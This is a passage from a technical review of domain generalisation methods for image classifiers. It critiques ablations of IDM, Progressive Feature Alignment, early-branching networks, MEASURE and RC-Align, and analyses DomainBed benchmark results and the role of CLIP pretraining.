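where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants and $L^*$ reflects label noise. The first term measures how much the weights reveal about each training domain. Gradient matching reduces it, because the weights can learn about a domain only through the updates. The second term measures how much the representation reveals about the domain, and representation matching reduces that. But a learner can match representations only across the training domains, while $I(z;D)$ covers all domains. The gap between the two shrinks as $I(\theta;D_i)$ falls, so representation matching also depends on gradient matching.

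Dong and colleagues conclude that neither kind of matching is sufficient alone, but an upper bound with two terms does not show that a method controlling only one of them must fail. The bound also gives no reason for a warm-up, because the information in $\theta$ is at most the sum of what each update adds, and a warm-up leaves the early updates unpenalised. The reason for the delay is practical, since enforcing invariance too early may stop the network from learning useful correlations.

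IDM matches distributions one dimension at a time by sorting the values within each domain's batch and penalising differences between values of the same rank. Suppose one dimension has values 3, 1 and 2 in one domain and 2, 6 and 4 in another. Sorted, they are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6), and the averages at each rank are 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The penalty is the mean squared distance from those averages, which is about 1.17. Comparing sorted values can reveal differences that means and variances miss, such as the difference between a normal and a uniform distribution with the same mean and variance.

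However, it ignores how dimensions vary together, so the two domains in the earlier example, with correlations of +0.5 and −0.5, would match perfectly. Representation matching would also miss the unstable feature $x_2$ when its relationship to the label reverses between two training domains, because its overall distribution is the same in both. The gradients reveal this reversal, as in the earlier comparison with CORAL. This is a more concrete reason to combine representation and gradient matching than the bound provides.

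The component analysis shows what each part adds. The moving average in the table carries information about the gradients over from earlier batches.

| Version | Colored MNIST | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| Representation matching only | 57.7% | 68.4% |
| Gradient matching only, with warm-up | 71.1% | 67.1% |
| Both, without warm-up | 68.8% | 66.9% |
| Both, without the moving average | 64.0% | 68.0% |
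| Full IDM | 72.0% | 68.3% |

Warm-up raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on Colored MNIST and 1.4 on OfficeHome. Both comparisons keep the losses fixed, so they separate the effect of timing from that of the added loss. Most of the Colored MNIST gain comes from the domain where the correlation between colour and label reverses, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 68.3%.

On OfficeHome, delaying the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.3%, but leaving it out altogether gave 68.4%. The warm-up may therefore have helped only by reducing the time that a harmful penalty was active. The evidence that timing matters is stronger on Colored MNIST, where gradient matching is essential. Even so, an experiment that applied the penalty early and then dropped it would help separate the effect of order from the effect of applying the penalty for less time.

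Dong and colleagues also used test-domain data to choose hyperparameters, including the length of the warm-up, which was drawn from between 0 and all 5,000 training steps. The version with warm-up therefore had an extra setting to fit to the unseen domain. On Colored MNIST, the moving average added 8 points and mattered more than the warm-up.

The evidence for sorting is weaker than Dong and colleagues report. They compare IDM without representation matching, listed at 72.0%, with a method that matches only the means and variances of gradients, listed at 70.7%. But 72.0% is the score of full IDM. Without representation matching, IDM scored 71.1%, so the gap is 0.4 points rather than 1.3.

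### Starting with the closest domains

Another option is to order the domains themselves. Serpoosh proposes Progressive Feature Alignment, which mixes features from pairs of similar domains first and adds more distant pairs later. It builds on ADRMX, which picks pairs at random. Serpoosh argues that mixing very different domains, such as flat clip art and detailed photographs, can produce features unlike those of any real image.

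For each class $c$, the method averages the features in each domain to get a centroid $\mu_{c,i}$. The distance between domains $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_c(i,j) = \frac{\|\mu_{c,i}-\mu_{c,j}\|_2}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\sigma_c$ measures the spread of the class around its centroids. The method recalculates these distances every 20 steps. It mixes only pairs with a distance of at most 0.6 for the first 1,500 steps, then pairs up to 0.75 until step 3,500, and all pairs for the remaining 1,500 steps.

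Serpoosh gives average distances for OfficeHome. If every class had these averages, the schedule would be:

| Unseen domain | Steps 0–1,500 | Steps 1,500–3,500 | Steps 3,500–5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Clipart–Product | All three pairs | All three pairs |
| Clipart | Art–Product, Product–Real | All three pairs | All three pairs |
| Product | None | Art–Clipart | All three pairs |
| Real | Art–Clipart, Art–Product | All three pairs | All three pairs |

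In three of the four cases, the ordering ends by step 1,500. In the fourth, mixing does not start until step 1,500, so the schedule begins as a warm-up. The ordered version also mixes fewer pairs overall than a version that uses every pair from the start.

The method varies the mixing ratio as well. One domain gets a weight of

$$\alpha = 0.5 + 0.2\Big(1 - \frac{D_c(i,j)}{0.7}\Big),$$

and the other gets the rest. The stated purpose is to avoid even mixtures of distant domains, but the formula does the opposite for most distances. Identical centroids give a 70:30 split, while a distance of 0.7 gives 50:50.

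The ablation compares these choices:

| Version | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ADRMX | 83.0% | 68.3% |
| Random pairs | 84.0% | 69.7% |
| Ordered pairs, fixed 50:50 ratio | 85.1% | 68.8% |
| Ordered pairs, varying ratio | 88.6% | 75.2% |

The full method beats random pairing by 4.6 points on PACS and 5.5 on OfficeHome. With a fixed ratio, ordered pairing is only 1.1 points better than random pairing on PACS and 0.9 points worse on OfficeHome. The ratio used for random pairing is unclear, so the ablation does not cleanly isolate the effect of the order.

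The thesis attributes the remaining gain of 6.4 points to the varying ratio, but the ratio probably varies too little to explain it. At the average OfficeHome distances, which run from 0.48 to 0.82, the weights stay between about 0.44 and 0.56, close to an even mixture.

There are other reasons to doubt the highest scores. Changing the ratio threshold, the update frequency or the weight of the contrastive loss always lowered OfficeHome accuracy to between 69.0% and 70.4%. One of those comparisons lists the default version at 70.8% instead of 75.2%. If 70.8% is correct, the gain over random pairing is 1.1 points. On PACS, the accuracies for the seven classes average 84.8%, and only one exceeds the 88.6% reported overall.

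Serpoosh also added random pairs, 10% in the first stage and 20% in the second. Average accuracy stayed at 88.6% on PACS and 75.2% on OfficeHome. If the exact order caused a gain of around five points, disturbing it should have lowered accuracy. Serpoosh does not test the reverse order, with the most distant domains first, which would be the most direct check.

### Where in the network to separate or align features

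Network depth gives a different kind of order, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In Iterative Feature Matching, matching features at every layer worked better than matching them only at the last. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead ask how early a network should separate class information from domain information.

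Their network has two branches, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the domain. A penalty discourages the class branch from producing features that depend on those of the domain branch. For a batch of $b$ images, it equals

$$\frac{1}{(b-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between the images' class features, $L$ contains those between their domain features, and $H$ subtracts averages. In the earlier batch with a cat and a dog from each of two domains, if the domain features group the images by domain, the penalty is 0 when the class features group them by class and 4/9 when they group them by domain. After training, only the class branch remains.

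In earlier designs, the branches shared almost the whole network and each had its own small output layer. Chen and colleagues object that the best class features should not depend on domain features. Their proof shows that such features should not change when the same object appears in another domain, but not that sharing layers prevents the network from learning them. Even a completely separate class branch receives domain information, because its input is the same image. A more likely problem is that the loss for predicting the domain also trains the shared layers to preserve domain information. Blocking that loss from the shared layers would test this explanation.

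The ablation is careful. It divides each network into four blocks and changes only how many the branches share. It keeps the losses the same, uses no extra data augmentation, and chooses hyperparameters using held-out images from the training domains. DeiT and T2T are vision transformers.

| Blocks shared by the branches | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT | T2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no second branch | 79.8% | 83.1% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
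| None | 80.7% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| First block | 81.0% | 84.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| First two | 80.5% | 82.9% | 85.2% | 83.2% |
| First three | 80.0% | 82.0% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| All four | 78.3% | 81.7% | 83.6% | 82.1% |

These are average accuracies on PACS. Sharing only the first block beats sharing all four by 2.0 to 3.0 points on every backbone. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single difference, because the error bars on individual averages are up to a point wide. Accuracy on sketches changes most with ResNet-50, rising from 66.4% to 77.7%. A small network on rotated digits shows the same pattern, with 98.0% for sharing one layer and 95.9% for sharing all four.

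The extra branch adds parameters during training, so Chen and colleagues also trained the early-branching ResNet-18 without the independence penalty. It scored 80.2%, compared with 81.0% with the penalty and 79.8% for ERM. The benefit over ERM is small, but putting the split in the wrong place can lower the score by more than the penalty raises it. The comparison separates the effect of the split's position from that of the loss. It does not test the position of the penalty, which always acts on the outputs of the two branches.

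*MEASURE* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies alignment at several depths. The task is to identify a person's sleep stage from recordings of brain activity, with each person treated as a domain. These signals differ considerably between people. For example, insomnia patients typically have more high-frequency activity and less slow-wave sleep.

Ordinary contrastive learning pulls together recordings of the same stage from different people, but the features can still contain information that the recordings do not share. Some of this comes from the individual. MEASURE tries to remove it by making the features from each person more spread out, so that they do not form tight personal clusters. In terms of information,

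$$I(z;D) = H(z) - H(z\mid D),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Raising the second entropy lowers the domain information as long as the first does not rise just as much.

Jo and colleagues argue that doing this only at the last layer can make the features less varied. Sleep stages differ in both fast and slow patterns, and different layers capture different time scales. MEASURE therefore works in two stages:

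1. It trains the encoder with the contrastive and entropy losses on features from several layers at once.
2. It freezes the encoder and passes those features to a transformer, which makes a prediction from each level and combines the results.

MEASURE's design gives another reason to align several levels. In a standard network, an intermediate layer affects the prediction only through the last layer, so domain information that the last layer discards does no harm. MEASURE sends intermediate features directly to the transformer. If those features still identify the person, aligning the last layer would not keep that information out of the prediction.

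Jo and colleagues report that MEASURE outperforms earlier methods on two sleep datasets, SleepEDF-20 and MASS. This result doesn't isolate the effect of aligning at several layers, because MEASURE also changes the loss. A fair comparison would apply the same loss to the last layer alone and to several layers, with its total strength held fixed, since each additional layer otherwise adds another penalty. Even this would test where to align but not when, because all the layers are aligned at the same time.

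### Aligning inside a meta-learning step

The order of alignment can also be set within each update. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, propose RC-Align, which takes an alignment step on some training domains and then tests the result on another. They designed it for cases where both the appearance of a class and its frequency change between domains.

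Let domain $i$ be the one held out, and let $-i$ stand for the mixture of the others. Yeom and colleagues prove that

$$R_i \le R_{-i} + \sum_c |\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)|\,R_{-i,c} + \kappa\sum_c \pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c}).$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss, $R_{-i,c}$ is the loss on class $c$, $\pi$ gives the class proportions and $\kappa$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution of features into the other.

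In the middle term, changes in class frequency matter less when the classifier is accurate on every class. In the earlier example, class A makes up 80% of one domain and 20% of another. If the error on each class is 5%, the term equals $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.05$, or 6 percentage points. It approaches zero as the class errors do.

RC-Align then works as follows:

1. Hold out one training domain and compute a centroid for each class in each of the others.
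2. Take a gradient step on the remaining domains to reduce the classification loss plus an alignment loss. The alignment loss pulls each image towards the centroids of its class in other domains and away from other centroids.
3. Evaluate the updated network on the held-out domain, and use the result to update the original weights.

The theory gives little support for the alignment loss. Yeom and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein term, without $\kappa$, is at most the sum of the alignment loss, the spread of the features and the diameter of the feature space. But the distance between two distributions cannot exceed the diameter of the space that contains them. The inequality therefore holds whatever the alignment loss is, and reducing that loss does not guarantee that the distributions become closer. They also show that the inner step reduces the combined loss under strong assumptions,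 but so does ordinary gradient descent.

Nesting also changes the objective, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Let $J$ be the combined loss in step 2 and $\eta$ the size of that step. For a small step, the loss on the held-out domain afterwards is approximately

$$R_i(\theta - \eta\nabla J) \approx R_i(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla R_i(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta).$$

The last term rewards gradients that point in the same direction in the held-out domain as in the others. Nesting therefore implicitly encourages gradient alignment, which is similar in aim to the explicit penalty in IDM. Removing the nested step would also remove this reward, so a better control would keep the alignment loss, drop the nesting and add the gradient term directly.

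Yeom and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on datasets with many rare classes, but these overall scores do not separate the effect of the nesting from that of the alignment loss. MLDG, an earlier method that uses the same kind of nesting without this alignment loss, had the same average accuracy as ERM (68.7%) in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, which suggests that nesting alone adds little.

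## How staged methods compare on standard benchmarks

Most comparisons of domain generalisation methods use DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in 2020. Earlier studies had used different networks, data and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better method. DomainBed runs every method under the same conditions. Larger pretrained networks have since changed which methods lead.

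### The DomainBed protocol

DomainBed hides each domain of a dataset in turn and averages the results. For each method and hidden domain, the procedure is:

1. Split every domain at random. Use 80% of the images for training or final testing, and keep 20% for choosing hyperparameters.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of the alignment loss, and train a network with each.
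3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a stated model-selection rule, and test it on the hidden domain.
4. Repeat the whole procedure three times with new splits, hyperparameters and starting weights, then report the mean and its standard error.

Many earlier studies repeated only the training, which ignores the luck in the hyperparameter search. Repeating the search as well takes a lot of compute, and the first DomainBed study, which did so, trained 45,900 networks.

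The third step is the most contentious, because the learner has no validation images from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the unseen domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains with each training domain left out in turn, and picks the hyperparameters that do best on the domains left out. It then trains on all the training domains with those hyperparameters.
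- **Test-domain validation** picks the network that does best on the 20% split of the hidden domain. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it as an oracle. They allow it one query for each of the 20 combinations and no early stopping.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, because that choice also requires an assumption about the unseen domain.

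### The datasets

The datasets differ in what changes between domains:

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Main change between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three levels of agreement between colour and label | 2 | 70,000 | Link between colour and label |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | Drawing style |
| VLCS | Four photo collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | How each collection selected and framed its photos |
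| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product photos, everyday photos | 65 | 15,588 | Style and background |
| TerraIncognita | Four wildlife cameras | 10 | 24,788 | Location, and how common each animal is |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 | Style, over a wider range than PACS |

DomainBed also includes Rotated MNIST, whose domains are digits rotated by different angles. Nearly every method scores about 98% on it, so it is of little use for comparing them.

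Every method trains on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, and sometimes on greyscale ones, for all the datasets except the two made from digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal" because it makes a network less sensitive to whatever it alters, so even the ERM baseline discourages some non-robust features. They allow no augmentation on the digits, where anyone who knows how the dataset was made could remove the colour.

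### Why ERM became the baseline to beat

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 study, ERM beat the best published results on all four datasets for which the study lists them. It scored 85.7% on PACS (previous best 84.5%) and 67.5% on OfficeHome (previous best 65.5%). When they ran nine methods under the same conditions, none beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. With training-domain validation, the averages over seven datasets ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%, and ERM averaged 67.0%.

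The strong baseline result has four suspected causes: a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18), stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. The result showed that much of the earlier progress could have come from weak baselines. It did not show that alignment is useless, because all four changes could improve the specialised methods too.

### Accuracy by method

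The next table adds later methods to the comparison. All figures are percentages. The last column averages PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, the four datasets that all sources cover.

Several rows list alternatives to aligning representations. Mixup, a form of augmentation, trains on blends of images from different domains. Fish encourages agreement between the gradients of different domains, and Fishr matches the variances of those gradients. Model parameter averaging (MPA), like SWAD, averages model weights. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network. CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP with a loss that uses its text encoder, and averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

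A dagger (†) marks a method with no independent result in the table, only scores from the team that proposed it.

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResNet-50, training-domain validation, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz* | | | | | | | |
| ERM | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 69.5 |
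| IRM | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 69.3 |
| DANN | 51.5 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 78.7 ± 0.3 | 65.4 ± 0.6 | 48.4 ± 0.5 | 38.4 ± 0.0 | 69.3 |
| CORAL | 51.7 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.5 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 69.7 |
| Mixup | 51.9 ± 0.1 | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | 70.0 |
| *ResNet-50, training-domain validation, from Yeom and colleagues (no standard errors)* | | | | | | | |
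| ERM | – | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | – | 68.9 |
| IRM | – | 83.5 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | – | 68.5 |
| DANN | – | 83.7 | 78.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | – | 68.7 |
| CORAL | – | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | – | 70.3 |
| SWAD | – | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | – | 72.0 |
| RC-Align † | – | 87.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 52.6 | – | 73.0 |
| *ResNet-50, test-domain validation, from Dong and colleagues* | | | | | | | |
| ERM | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 0.1 | 70.9 |
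| IRM | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 84.5 ± 1.1 | 76.9 ± 0.6 | 63.0 ± 2.7 | 50.5 ± 0.7 | 28.0 ± 5.1 | 68.7 |
| DANN | 57.0 ± 1.0 | 85.2 ± 0.2 | 79.7 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 0.8 | 50.6 ± 0.4 | 38.3 ± 0.1 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 58.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.2 | 68.4 ± 0.2 | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 41.8 ± 0.1 | 71.5 |
| Mixup | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.3 | 68.0 ± 0.2 | 54.4 ± 0.3 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | 71.8 |
| Fish | 61.8 ± 0.8 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 77.8 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 2.9 | 50.8 ± 0.4 | 43.4 ± 0.3 | 70.1 |
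| Fishr | 68.8 ± 1.4 | 86.9 ± 0.2 | 78.2 ± 0.2 | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 53.6 ± 0.4 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 71.7 |
| IDM † | 72.0 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 0.2 | 52.8 ± 0.5 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 71.7 |
| *CLIP ViT-B/16, recommended hyperparameters, from Teterwak and colleagues (no standard errors)* | | | | | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 97.0 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 33.2 | 59.5 | 74.5 |
| ERM | – | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 39.0 | 50.5 | 69.3 |
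| CORAL | – | 83.2 | 78.5 | 73.2 | 39.6 | 50.6 | 68.6 |
| SWAD | – | 92.4 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 49.0 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| MIRO | – | 96.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 79.4 |
| MIRO with MPA | – | 97.2 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 81.5 |
| CLIPood | – | 96.8 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 58.5 | 63.6 | 81.8 |

Comparisons are safest within a group. In the first DomainBed study, test-domain validation alone raised ERM's accuracy on TerraIncognita from 47.2% to 52.7%. That 5.5-point gain is larger than the gap between ERM and any other method in the study on the same dataset under training-domain validation.

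With ResNet-50, SWAD beats ERM by about three points on average without domain labels or alignment. RC-Align, which aligns classes across domains inside a meta-learning step, scores one point higher than SWAD. IDM matches Fishr and Mixup on these four datasets, so its lead in the full benchmark must come from the other datasets.

A method can rank very differently in two runs of the same protocol. MMD had the highest test-domain average of the nine methods in the first study, 69.4% over seven datasets. In the later comparison by Dong and colleagues, it tied for last among 22 methods with 66.9%. Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, where MMD scored 39.8% in the first study and 23.5% in the second. The second score has a standard error of 9.4 points, which suggests that at least one of the three repeats failed outright.

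### Which gains exceed run-to-run variation

The table subtracts ERM's score from each method's and combines the two standard errors to show which gains are more than luck. It covers the test-domain results, which have standard errors for both old and new methods.

| Dataset | Mixup | CORAL | Fishr | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +0.6 ± 0.3 | +0.8 ± 0.5 | +11.0 ± 1.4 | +14.2 ± 1.0 |
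| PACS | +0.1 ± 0.4 | +0.4 ± 0.6 | +0.2 ± 0.4 | +0.9 ± 0.4 |
| VLCS | +0.5 ± 0.4 | +0.1 ± 0.4 | +0.6 ± 0.4 | +0.5 ± 0.5 |
| OfficeHome | +1.6 ± 0.5 | +2.0 ± 0.5 | +1.8 ± 0.5 | +1.9 ± 0.5 |
| TerraIncognita | +1.4 ± 0.4 | −0.2 ± 0.4 | +0.6 ± 0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.6 |
| DomainNet | −1.7 ± 0.1 | +0.5 ± 0.1 | +0.5 ± 0.2 | +0.5 ± 0.2 |

With only three repeats per method, a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. By that standard, none of the four methods beats ERM on PACS or VLCS. Fishr and IDM clearly beat ERM on Colored MNIST. All four methods beat ERM on OfficeHome by similar amounts, so IDM's combination of gradient and representation matching has no visible advantage over blending images there.

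The OfficeHome gain is small but seems real. CORAL and Mixup also beat ERM on OfficeHome in the first study, by 1.5 and 1.4 points with test-domain validation. Mixup's gain on TerraIncognita is less certain, since it was only 0.2 points in the first study. With 24 comparisons in the table, we should expect about one to pass the test by chance.

In each study, DANN with test-domain validation beats ERM by 2.1 to 2.3 points on VLCS and trails it by 3.0 to 3.3 points on DomainNet. Averaging over the two datasets would hide this pattern. VLCS has only five classes and consists entirely of photographs, so hiding the source of an image may remove little label information. DomainNet has 345 classes and much larger differences in style.

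RC-Align's results on the standard benchmarks come without standard errors. Its largest gain over ERM, 6.5 points on TerraIncognita, is probably more than noise, since standard errors on that dataset ranged from 0.3 to 1.4 points in the first study with training-domain validation. Its one-point average lead over SWAD is too small to judge without repeated runs, especially as SWAD does better on PACS.

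### A planted feature and a change of style

Colored MNIST and PACS test different abilities, so a method can do well on one without improving on the other. Colored MNIST tests whether a method can avoid relying on colour, the non-robust feature deliberately added to the data, while PACS tests whether it can recognise a familiar class in an unfamiliar style.

The average score on Colored MNIST is misleading because only one of its three domains tests whether a method resists the planted feature. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% on the three domains. The first two scores look good only because the training data included the domain with the reversed correlation. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other, it agrees 45% of the time overall and is nearly useless. ERM then relies on shape, which predicts the label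 correctly 75% of the time.

When the reversed domain is hidden, training-domain validation favours networks that use colour, even if the search also produced one that uses shape. Under this rule, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed domain. The choice of algorithm made little difference because the rule would have rejected a good solution.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation fails for a different reason. With two training domains, each trial trains on one and validates on the other. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other. A network that learns colour from one domain does very badly on the other, so a network that learns almost nothing gets a better validation score of 50%. This probably explains why many methods scored close to 50% on the domains where they had scored over 70% with training-domain validation.

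The methods' scores diverge once models are selected by test-domain validation. On the reversed domain, ERM rose to 30.0%, CORAL scored 29.4% and IRM reached 65.2%. MMD scored 50.2%, with a standard error of 0.3, which is what a classifier that ignores the image would get. MMD's advantage over ERM on this domain adds almost a full point to its seven-dataset average, where it led ERM by only half a point. Its first place in that ranking may therefore depend on a network that learned to ignore the image.

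Colored MNIST also accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.5 points by which IDM beats ERM on the seven-dataset average. In a separate test that used only the reversed domain, Dong and colleagues trained each method ten times and again chose the model by test-domain accuracy. IDM scored 70.6% and Fishr 71.2%, so IDM's lead over Fishr in the main table did not reappear. An ordinary network trained on greyscale digits scored 71.0%, so knowing to remove colour was as effective as using either algorithm.

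On PACS, ERM with training-domain validation scored 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 77.9% on cartoons. Cartoons and sketches leave the most room for improvement, and they require a method to recognise shapes drawn in a new way. Removing a spurious correlation does not directly help a method do this, which fits the direct-effect method's weak results on PACS.

### Staged methods and their baselines

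Most staged methods have results only from the teams that proposed them, and those teams used very different baselines. The table compares each method's PACS score with the ERM score from the same study.

| Method | Backbone | ERM | Staged or selective method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSS | ResNet-18 | 79.5% | 84.4% | 4.9 |
| DomainDrop | ResNet-18 | 81.0% | 86.7% | 5.7 |
| Early branching | ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 81.0% | 1.2 |
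| Early branching | ResNet-50 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 1.6 |
| DMDA | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 88.1% | 2.6 |
| RC-Align | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 87.5% | 2.0 |
| IDM | ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 87.6% | 0.9 |

With ResNet-50, ERM's score varies by 3.6 points between studies, which is more than any method gains over it. In the early-branching study, switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised ERM's score by 3.3 points. The largest gains in the table were measured with ResNet-18. They might shrink with ResNet-50, but these results can't show whether they would, because DomainDrop and IRSS also differ from the other methods in their losses and training set-up.

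DMDA allows a slightly better comparison because its study and the RC-Align study list the same ERM scores on all four datasets they share. On those datasets, DMDA averages 71.6%, between CORAL at 70.3% and SWAD at 72.0%. Pruning and then aligning, as DMDA does, worked about as well as SWAD's weight averaging, which is much simpler.

A staged method's overall score also does not show whether the staging helped. Yeom and colleagues tested the parts of RC-Align in an ablation on VLCS. Adding the alignment loss to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. Putting that loss inside the meta-learning step raised it to 80.2%, and adding Manifold Mixup, which blends the representations of training images, raised it to 81.0%. Accuracy on the worst domain rose at each step too, from 64.3% to 66.9%, 67.4% and then 68.5%.

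The loss accounts for 2.1 of the 3.5 points and the nesting for 0.6, which is less than the blending adds. ERM's standard error on VLCS was 0.3 in the first DomainBed study, so a gain of 0.6 could easily be noise. The meta-learning step also lengthens training. RC-Align took 1.45 times as long to train as ERM on OfficeHome, while IDM added only about 5% to training time on DomainNet.

Yeom and colleagues do give standard errors for a second set of benchmarks, in which some classes are rare and class proportions differ between domains. On the DomainNet version, RC-Align scored 63.8 ± 0.1, about two points above the best earlier method. But ERM scores 97.1% on the PACS version, compared with its usual 85.5%, and 75.3% on the TerraIncognita version, compared with its usual 46.1%. The test domains are probably also in the training data. If so, these results measure performance on rare classes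 more than on unseen domains.

Other staged methods are even harder to compare. Iterative Feature Matching and ISR have mainly been used to test a theory, on synthetic data, altered digits and datasets such as Waterbirds. Pei and colleagues trained HCD from scratch on Camelyon17 and iWildCam to avoid any influence from pretraining. This makes it easier to see what the network learned from the data, but the results can't be compared directly with those of DomainBed's pretrained networks.

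The fixed tuning budget can also affect the ranking, because twenty random trials cover two hyperparameters much better than they cover five. Dong and colleagues suggest this as one reason for IDM's weak result on TerraIncognita, since IDM has more hyperparameters than most of its competitors. A larger budget could help staged methods, which often have a separate strength or start time for each step.

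### What pretraining contributes

A more basic problem is that large pretrained networks can already have trained on images from a domain that is absent from the fine-tuning data. CLIP, for example, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, which include plenty of sketches, cartoons and clip art.

Teterwak and colleagues tested how much this matters. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well CLIP already matched each test image to its correct label. Let $f_I(x)$ be CLIP's representation of an image and $f_T(t_y)$ its representation of a caption such as "a photo of a dog". The score is the cosine similarity

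$$\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t_y)}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t_y)\|}.$$

They discarded images below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where images often contained the class name as text. They then split the rest at 0.21 into well-fitted and poorly fitted images. They trained every method on the full, unsplit training domains. The figures below are averages over the five non-digit DomainBed datasets.

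| Method | Well-fitted images | Poorly fitted images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood scores 27.6 points lower on poorly fitted images than on well-fitted ones. Some of that loss is unrelated to domain generalisation, because poorly fitted images are also harder. They often show a small object in a busy scene, and even a network trained on the test domain scores 15.2 points lower on them. CLIPood trails that network by 6.3 points on well-fitted images and by 18.7 on poorly fitted ones, so the gap left to close is about three times as large on the poorly fitted images.

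Much of the gap between CLIPood and the network trained on the test domain comes from TerraIncognita. On that dataset's poorly fitted images, CLIPood scores 19.9% and the network trained on the test domain scores 83.2%. Without TerraIncognita, CLIPood's average gap would be 0.4 points on well-fitted images and 7.6 on the rest. The gap would still be larger on poorly fitted images, but the difference would be smaller than it is with TerraIncognita included.

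Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining provides and largely fail to learn new, general features. The PACS results support this convincingly, since CLIP without fine-tuning scores 98.5% on the well-fitted images and no method that trains only on the other domains beats it. But on poorly fitted OfficeHome images, CLIPood raises accuracy from 48.1% to 63.9%, so it does learn something useful. The size of the contrast between well-fitted and poorly fitted images also depends on the threshold that separates them, which Teterwak and colleagues set where accuracy after fine-tuning began to rise.

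Teterwak and colleagues also compared each test image with its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, the web images on which this version of CLIP had trained. The similarity between the two images predicted accuracy much less well than the match between the test image and its label.

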